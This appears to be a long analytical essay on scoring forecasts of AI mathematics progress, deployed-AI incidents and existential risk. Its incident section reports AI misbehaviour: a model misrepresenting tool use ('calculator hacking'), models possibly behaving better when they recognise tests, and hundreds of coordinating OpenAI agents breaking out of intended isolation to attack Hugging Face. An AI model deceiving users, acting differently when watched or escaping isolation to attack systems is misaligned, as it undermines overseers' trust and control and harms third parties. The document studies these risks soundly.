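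Forecasters who gave low probabilities often argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If that rate were constant, the chance of at least one solution in any given year would be about 4 percent, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 1,300. Two arrived within 11 weeks, and OpenAI had also released hundreds of other new results in October, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the base-rate forecast's failure. For anyone who extrapolated from the history of human mathematics, this was a regime shift in the strict sense, a lasting change in the process that produces proofs.

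It is harder to tell whether this was a shift for someone who followed AI's mathematical ability. In Murphy and colleagues' paper, the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, by 2030, up from 19 percent. But many panellists thought the prize problems needed a different kind of creativity, and treated progress on benchmarks as almost irrelevant to solving them.

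### When the fine print decides the score

LEAP had asked about the Millennium problems directly, in a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50 percent and another quarter giving 10 percent or less.

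Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities cited the base rate, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis had the right problem and was off by only a couple of months, but he had the wrong company. His prediction deserves modest credit because it was picked out afterwards, and it would have been a miss if scored as a forecast about DeepMind.

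These forecasts are awkward to score because, under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", even though AI has solved two of the problems.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the two-year rule justified a forecast of almost zero for 2027. He was pleased at what this would do for his Brier score. He gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. On the 2027 question he will score 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01, so the lower forecast gets the better score even though AI did what the question seems to ask about during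 that period.

The outcome of the 2030 question depends on how quickly the institute acts. If it recognises either proof by then, Mayland scores 0.36 and the median expert 0.64. If it takes seven years, as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, Mayland scores 0.16 and the expert 0.04. The logarithmic score gives the same two rankings. Both scoring rules are sound here, since both forecasters were answering the question as written. But readers who want to know who understood AI better should be wary of the ranking, because the institute's timetable can reverse it. A question about when a verified proof appears would be a better test of that understanding.

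### Very low forecasts before the proof

The superforecasters' 10 percent chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.81, which looks very poor. Claude did much worse on a similar question. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, it put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.999, only 23 percent worse than the superforecasters'. The gap is much wider on the logarithmic score, where the superforecasters get 2.3 and Claude gets 7.6.

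The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in their windows and in which problems count, but the superforecasters' forecast was clearly more useful. Someone who would take a precaution at a 2.5 percent risk would have taken it based on their forecast but not on Claude's. Claude's confidence was inconsistent even with Metaculus's distant median. If the chance of a proof were constant over time with a median nine years away, it would be about 0.8 percent in any 40 days. Claude later said its biggest error was not considering why someone would ask, since being asked was itself a sign that a proof might already exist.

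Until then, low forecasts had scored very well. The Metaculus community gave 1 percent on clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which covered the period before July 2025, and earned a Brier score of 0.0001. An evaluator who reviewed such questions in 2025 would have found a nearly perfect record and no sign of the coming jump. The community was also right about the mathematics, and in Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* it gave 92 percent to the hypothesis being true if anyone settled it by 2100, for a score of 0.0064. Averaging in questions like these would make the record on Riemann look good without correcting the one costly error, which was about the date.

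### Slow revisions and overreactions

Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters are adjusting slowly, as with the recession forecasts, even before anyone can score the forecasts. Views about AI have moved mostly in one direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also report that prediction markets and models based on computing power shifted earlier.

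LEAP surveyed the same 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, which fits their record of underestimating AI in the 2022 tournament. These changes suggest that people were slow to adjust, but they don't prove it, because the groups read the same news and one run of surprising progress could have moved every forecast.

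Forecasters who try to correct for updating too slowly can overshoot. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on real-money markets raised the probability that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028. It went from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction. Traders also put the probability of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 at 16 percent, and that will be the first of these forecasts anyone can score.

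## Forecasting incidents in deployed AI systems

Incidents in deployed AI systems are harder to forecast than benchmark results, and the forecasts are harder to score. Serious incidents are rare, the harm from an incident ranges from a wasted hour to many deaths, and one fault can cause hundreds of incidents at once.

### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no incident. If each use has the same chance $p$ of causing one and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The largest $p$ that still gives a clean record a 5 percent chance is

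$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 incidents. To rule out a rate above one incident per billion uses with the same confidence, testers would need three billion tests without an incident.

This is an upper bound, so using it as a best guess will usually produce a forecast that is far too high. Forecasting zero instead leads to an infinite logarithmic penalty at the first incident. To do better, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how often the previous model failed.

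The bound also assumes that tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model guess whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a clean record is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

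Repeating a single query many times can also miss a problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, and that small changes to the input changed the estimated risk.

Evaluators can estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer tests by breaking it into a chain of more likely events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does. If one response in ten reaches some level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a higher level, and so on for five levels, then the probability of reaching the fifth level is 1 in 100,000. Evaluators can estimate each step from a modest sample, but errors in the steps multiply, as they do when forecasters break a catastrophe into conditional steps.

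### Extrapolating to the worst query

A model that refuses a dangerous request today might answer the same request once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more queries than anyone has tested. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a set of test queries, say 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the evaluator can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.
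2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Rank the scores. The highest of 1,000 is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

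The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of queries with scores above $\psi$ falls exponentially in the tail:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

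Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and converting back gives

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},\qquad k=-\frac{1}{a},\quad C=e^{b/a}$$

so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. That factor is then two thirds, and the forecast for larger deployments is:

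| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

An evaluator who drew one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But the extrapolation is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the second measured value were 0.001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5 percent to 0.13 percent.

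The risk of an incident depends on all the queries a system receives, not only the worst one. If response $i$ has probability $p_i$ of showing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of $n$ responses shows it is $1-\prod(1-p_i)$, which can be high even when every $p_i$ is low. For example, a million queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure are almost certain to produce at least one failure.

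Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the ten highest.

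The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02, and these misses would barely affect a Brier score.

The argument for the Gumbel type is partly an analogy with how language models improve as training grows, and partly that the line usually fits. When the researchers sampled whole answers instead of calculating the probability of one sentence, many, but not all, of the extreme values fell close to a line. The longest extrapolation they tested was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold.

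### When usage or the model changes

The test and deployment queries in these experiments came from the same source, so the results can't show what happens when people start using a model differently. Suppose someone publishes a new attack that works half the time, and one query in 100,000 uses it. A million queries will include about ten attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed. A line fitted to earlier queries could not have predicted this. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt, and suggest refitting the line on live traffic. A new model also needs its own line, because its elicitation probabilities may be entirely different.

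To forecast how often a new model will misbehave once deployed, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, have the new one write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. They had changed the method after the model's release, but they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The study is one of the few sources of resolved forecasts about deployed systems, although it counts bad replies rather than harm.

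The comparison used the logarithmic score of the observed counts, which is a proper score. The forecasts beat a simple rule, which predicted the same rate as for the last model, in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. They beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. As with the "no change" rule in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the simple rule did well because most rates barely changed.

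The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On the logarithmic score, the penalty for that one error equals the combined penalty for about 38 categories with a true rate of 10 and a forecast of 5. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can fix the replay software.

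Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the study covers only August 2025 to March 2026 and one family of models. Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what models can do. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

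### Independent incidents and clusters

Total risk also depends on whether incidents happen independently. Suppose a company averages two incidents a month. If they are independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Clustered incidents can have the same average in at least two ways. The underlying rate might vary from month to month, which leads to a negative binomial distribution (here with a variance of 10). Or the company might have one isolated incident a month on average, plus a shared fault that occurs about once in 20 months and causes 20 incidents.

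| Model | Mean | Variance | Months with no incidents | Months with ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents | 2 | 2 | 14% | 0.005% |
| Varying rate | 2 | 10 | 45% | 3.7% |
| Shared fault | 2 | 21 | 35% | 4.9% |

If incidents are independent, a month with ten or more occurs about once in 1,800 years. If they cluster, such a month occurs about once every two years, even though most months have fewer incidents than they would under independence.

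A language model's misbehaviour rate could plausibly vary during deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

A short record may not include any clusters. Under the shared-fault model, the chance that a year passes without the fault is 55 percent. The incidents will then look independent, at a rate of one a month, and a forecaster who trusts that record will underestimate the average by half and the risk of a terrible month by far more.

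In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR (2026) confirmed in an independent investigation. The agents did not act independently, since about 1,200 had been exchanging messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

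According to METR's report, as quoted by the blogger Willison, the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. Suppose there were 30,000, and that 10,000 earlier runs had been clean. The bound of 3 in 10,000 would then allow about nine failures, and 700 would be practically impossible. But the bound applies only if each agent is a separate trial. Once agents can share what they find, 30,000 of them may be closer to one trial than to 30,000, much as many questions settled by one event count as roughly one question. Clean tests of single agents therefore provide little evidence about a group, and the isolation that justified treating agents separately can fail.

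### Where the outcomes come from

Scoring these forecasts requires a count of what happened, and every available count depends on who reports. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw heavily on news coverage and group several reports of the same event into one incident. A forecast of next year's total is therefore partly a forecast of what journalists will notice. The total also depends on what counts as one incident, since the Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one or as 700.

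People who use prediction markets have trouble deciding what counts as an incident caused by AI. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Manifold question about an AI incident that directly causes a billion dollars of damage, with each death counted as $10 million. In the discussion on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, someone asked whether the CrowdStrike software failure would count if ChatGPT had written the bug. The reply was that it would be hard to blame the AI fully if a person had reviewed and submitted the code.

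The question's writer planned to void the market for any year with borderline events but no clear ones. Suppose a year has a 2 percent chance of a clear disaster and a 10 percent chance of only a borderline one. The right forecast for the market is 2.2 percent (2/90), because the borderline years don't count. A reader could easily mistake that for the chance of anything alarming happening, which is 12 percent.

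New laws will provide a second source. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act sets a general deadline of 72 hours. It has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

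These reports will leave out a lot. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, a California official said at a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". A forecast that there would be a serious loss of control over AI agents that year would have been scored as wrong on a question that relied on California's count, even though it was right in the ordinary sense.

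Outsiders won't see the individual reports either. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public-records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Totals alone can't show whether incidents shared a cause.

### When a new duty looks like a rise

The number of reported incidents is the true number multiplied by the share reported. Suppose AI companies have 40 serious incidents every year and voluntarily disclose 10 percent of them. A law that raises the share to 60 percent would increase the reported count from 4 to 24. A forecaster who correctly expected no change in safety would then seem to have missed a sixfold increase, and one who predicted disaster would seem to have been right.

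Publicity can have the same effect. According to Mission Local, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own after OpenAI's announcement, and reporters later uncovered another OpenAI case from May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across the major companies. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a burst in the summer of 2026, though some of them had happened earlier.

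More breaks in the data are likely. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants SB 53's safeguards expanded, and the state announced its next steps in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California widens what developers must report, its incident count will rise even if nothing else changes. Other states might then follow, since *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

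An evaluator can limit the distortion from reporting changes by dating incidents by when they happened and counting them under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. An incident reported to three states should count once. The evaluator can also track a category that would have become public anyway, such as deaths. If that category stays flat while the total jumps, the jump more likely reflects better reporting than a real increase, though there may be too few deaths to tell.

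### Scoring frequency and severity separately

A forecast of total losses can be right for the wrong reasons. Twenty incidents a year at a million dollars each and one incident every 50 years at a billion dollars both average 20 million dollars a year, but they call for different precautions. Forecasters should therefore give one distribution for the number of incidents and another for the harm each one does. With the logarithmic score, the two parts add up:

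$$-\ln P(N)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln f(x_i)$$

Here $P(N)$ is the forecast probability of the number of incidents that occurred, and $f(x_i)$ is the forecast density at the severity of incident $i$. The formula assumes that the forecaster treats the severities as independent of each other and of the number of incidents.

Suppose three incidents occur in a year, costing $0.2 million, $1 million and $500 million. Forecaster D expected three incidents and Forecaster E expected eight, both with Poisson distributions. Both put the median cost at $1 million, but D gave costs a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude and E gave them a standard deviation of one and a half orders. Costs that vary this widely are best scored as logarithms, so that one huge loss doesn't outweigh the rest.

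| Forecast | Frequency | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.5 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| E | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| D's frequency with E's severity | 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

E has the better total score, but the total doesn't show that D was better at predicting the number of incidents. With separate scores, a user can combine D's forecast of the number of incidents with E's forecast of their severity. The severity result depends almost entirely on the 500-million-dollar loss, which D had given a chance of about 1 in 30 million. That one loss is strong evidence that D's severity range was too narrow, but only weak evidence that E's exact range is right. Checking tail calibration would take many more losses of this size.

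The severity score must never be used alone, because scoring only the incidents that happened brings back the forecaster's dilemma. The frequency score avoids this problem if it includes the quiet periods. It should also reward forecasters who allow for clusters of incidents. In a month with 12 incidents, the independent model from the earlier table scores 13.7 and the varying-rate model scores 5.3, where lower is better. In a month with two incidents, the independent model does better, scoring 1.3 against 2.2.

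For very small rates, the evaluator should decide how bad an underestimate is compared with an overestimate. The logarithmic score penalises underestimates more when the two errors are equal in absolute terms, but penalises overestimates more when they are equal as ratios. It penalises a rate forecast ten times too high nearly five times as much as one ten times too low. The score that Williams and colleagues used therefore gives a fairly small penalty for a tenfold underestimate of misbehaviour.

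Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, offer an adjustable alternative. Their score gives each probability level $t$ the weight

$$\omega(t)=(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$$

which plays the same role as the weights on action thresholds in Schervish's theorem. With $\alpha$ at 1 the score is close to the logarithmic one for small probabilities. At 1.5 it penalises a tenfold error about equally in either direction, and at 2 it penalises the underestimate nearly five times as heavily. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when someone forecasts zero. The score is proper for any fixed choice of these numbers.

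The choice of $\alpha$ can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating the chance that a small language model will produce a particular word, for chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A method with little bias often did best when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were balanced, and one that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. They could check the estimates against known probabilities, which nobody has for real-world incidents.

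The severity scale should also fit the purpose of the evaluation. Arnold and Llerena note that the Hugging Face break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so it would count as minor on a dollar scale. An evaluator who wants early warning of worse events should ask for separate forecasts of near misses, such as agents accessing systems they were meant to stay out of, and should define those near misses before the year begins.

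## Estimates of catastrophic risk that cannot yet be scored

Evaluators can eventually score forecasts of AI incidents because incidents recur, but human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to do the scoring. Survival would provide very little evidence about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. If humanity survives until then, their Brier scores are 0.00001 and 0.0009, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03, in favour of the lower forecast.

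### The tournament's estimates

Those two numbers are median forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A post by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the estimates for AI. A catastrophe means more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive. Both the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament later turned out to have underestimated AI capabilities.

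| Risk from AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9 percent chance of catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median expert gave 20 percent and 6 percent. Researchers already use such forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which studies whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, but notes how much the two groups disagreed.

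The superforecasters' estimates include a regime shift. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent over the eight years to 2030 and at 0.72 percent over the 20 years after that, so the risk per year rises almost 30-fold. They expected a decade without a catastrophe, so such a decade would not help confirm their figure for 2100.

Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' therefore fell from about nine to six.

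The estimates also depend on who took part. The effective altruism movement has long worried about AI, and commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Good forecasters also disagree with each other. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, says that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more drastic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

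The gap between the two groups hardly matters for some decisions. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

### Short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk

If the most accurate short-run forecasters shared a view of long-run risk, that view would deserve extra weight. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

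This is weaker evidence of "no link" than it sounds. With 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be significant. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25) and would fall short of significance about half the time.

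The resolved questions were also a poor test of whether forecasters could foresee abrupt change, for the same reasons that the "no change" rule did well on them. Sempere suspects that short-term questions teach forecasters that things change more slowly than people think, a lesson that may mislead them about the distant future. So even a strong correlation between accuracy and low risk estimates would have been hard to interpret.

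A bigger obstacle is that people who disagree about 2100 often agree about the near term, and no score can separate forecasters who give the same answers. The tournament report, as quoted in the same discussion, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that people who took AI risk very seriously made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

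I conclude only that the tournament's track record does not yet support either 0.38 percent or 3 percent. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either result would be evidence about when AGI arrives, but people who agree about that can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

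### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

The tournament asked yes-or-no questions. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the superforecasters, disagree about what skill on such questions is worth. In an earlier joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish bets that pay a fixed sum from exposures whose size can vary, and warn that using the first to protect against the second can be disastrous. Their example is the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw 20 million deaths.

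The first premise is arithmetic, and both men accept it. Let $P_x$ be the probability that a loss exceeds $x$. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from all outcomes above a threshold $K$ as

$$G_K=K\,P_K+\int_K^\infty P_x\,dx$$

The first term is the expected loss if every event above the threshold caused exactly $K$ of damage. The integral adds the expected damage beyond $K$, which a forecast of $P_K$ alone omits.

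Suppose two forecasters, Mild and Severe, both give a 1 percent chance that an AI disaster will kill more than $K = 10$ million people. Above $K$, both expect the probability of more than $x$ deaths to fall in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the reciprocal of the tail index used earlier, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Mild's $\alpha$ is 3 and Severe's is 1.1. The average death toll among disasters that exceed $K$ is $K\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

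| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths | 1% | 1% |
| More than 100 million deaths | 0.001% | 0.079% |
| More than 1 billion deaths | 0.000001% | 0.0063% |
| Average deaths if the threshold is passed | 15 million | 110 million |
| Expected deaths | 150,000 | 1.1 million |

Mild and Severe get the same score on the 10-million question however it resolves, but a precaution that prevented these disasters would save seven times as many lives under Severe's forecast than under Mild's. Part of that difference arises because Severe's formula allows more deaths than there are people. Capping deaths at 8 billion lowers Severe's average to 59 million, still about four times Mild's.

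Because the integral adds up yes-or-no probabilities at higher thresholds, asking about 100 million and 1 billion deaths as well would show how Mild and Severe differ. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of bets. That is a serious problem for losses with no practical limit, but a handful of thresholds covers most of the range for deaths.

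The objection has less force against the tournament's own questions. Extinction has a fixed toll, at least for people now alive, and a catastrophe as the tournament defined it kills between a tenth of humanity and all of it, so its severity can vary by a factor of ten at most. The two thresholds even reveal something about the tail. Dividing the superforecasters' medians for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, against 2 percent of nuclear ones. (Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what any one person believes.)

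Taleb's second premise is that probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. If a quantity has a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and its mean stays fixed while the spread parameter $\sigma$ rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 40 to 16 percent, but the share of the expected value that comes from outcomes above the mean rises from 60 to 84 percent. Taleb and colleagues conclude from examples like this that being good at predicting $P_K$ provides no information about $G_K$, which goes too far because the expected loss $G_K$ is $P_K$ multiplied by the average loss beyond $K$. A forecaster whose probability is wrong by a factor of ten will therefore have the expected loss wrong by the same factor, unless an error about severity happens to cancel it.

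A third premise concerns how errors in probability affect estimates of loss. With a heavy tail, the loss level that has probability $P$ of being exceeded is proportional to $P^{-1/\alpha}$. Halving $P$ raises that level by 26 percent if $\alpha$ is 3 and multiplies it by four if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues put $\alpha$ well below 1 for pandemics and wars, and prove that a bounded error in the probability can then correspond to an infinite average error in the loss. The proof requires probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster knows that $P$ lies between 0.5 and 2 percent, the uncertainty in the loss level at $\alpha=0.5$ is large but finite, a factor of 16.

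Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tails a "masquerade". They prefer extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of the tail from the largest past events. They consider averages too unreliable because, for one common heavy-tailed distribution, they calculate that an average would need 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a thin-tailed one. Extreme value theory suits pandemics, which have centuries of records. It is of little use for AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to fit a tail to, and if AI changes the process that produces disasters, a tail estimated from past disasters may no longer apply.

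Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting was never meant to measure tails. The US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. On those questions, the programme's Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than its competitors', including those of a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

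Tetlock and colleagues' stronger argument is that taking precautions also requires judging probabilities. Taleb and colleagues concede that some claims of risk are frivolous and limit their advice to systemic risks that can multiply, as an infection does. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a disaster story must be before even Taleb would ignore it. Without an answer, anyone with a frightening story about a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, could veto it. The mathematics of heavy tails can't provide that answer, so somebody has to judge a probability, explicitly or implicitly.

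Each side also gives an example of how much better probabilities matter. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 percent. The two examples are compatible because a revision changes a decision only when it crosses the probability at which someone would act. Moving from 15 to 17 percent matters only to someone whose threshold lies in that range, while moving from 1 to 10 percent crosses the thresholds of most people who could take a small precaution against a terrible loss.

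Tetlock and Taleb still disagree about the paper they wrote together. Tetlock and colleagues cite it as recognising that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb and colleagues say it means the opposite. The paper warns against substituting one kind of forecast for the other, which is compatible with both readings. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI is far below the range of 10 to 90 percent in which they proved their skill.

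### Scoring forecasters against a panel

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030, because their outcomes won't be known in time to score the forecasts. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher when these predictions were closer to what those groups actually said. The method rewards knowing what the panel believes, which is a reasonable substitute for accuracy if the panel is roughly right and its members reason from the same evidence.

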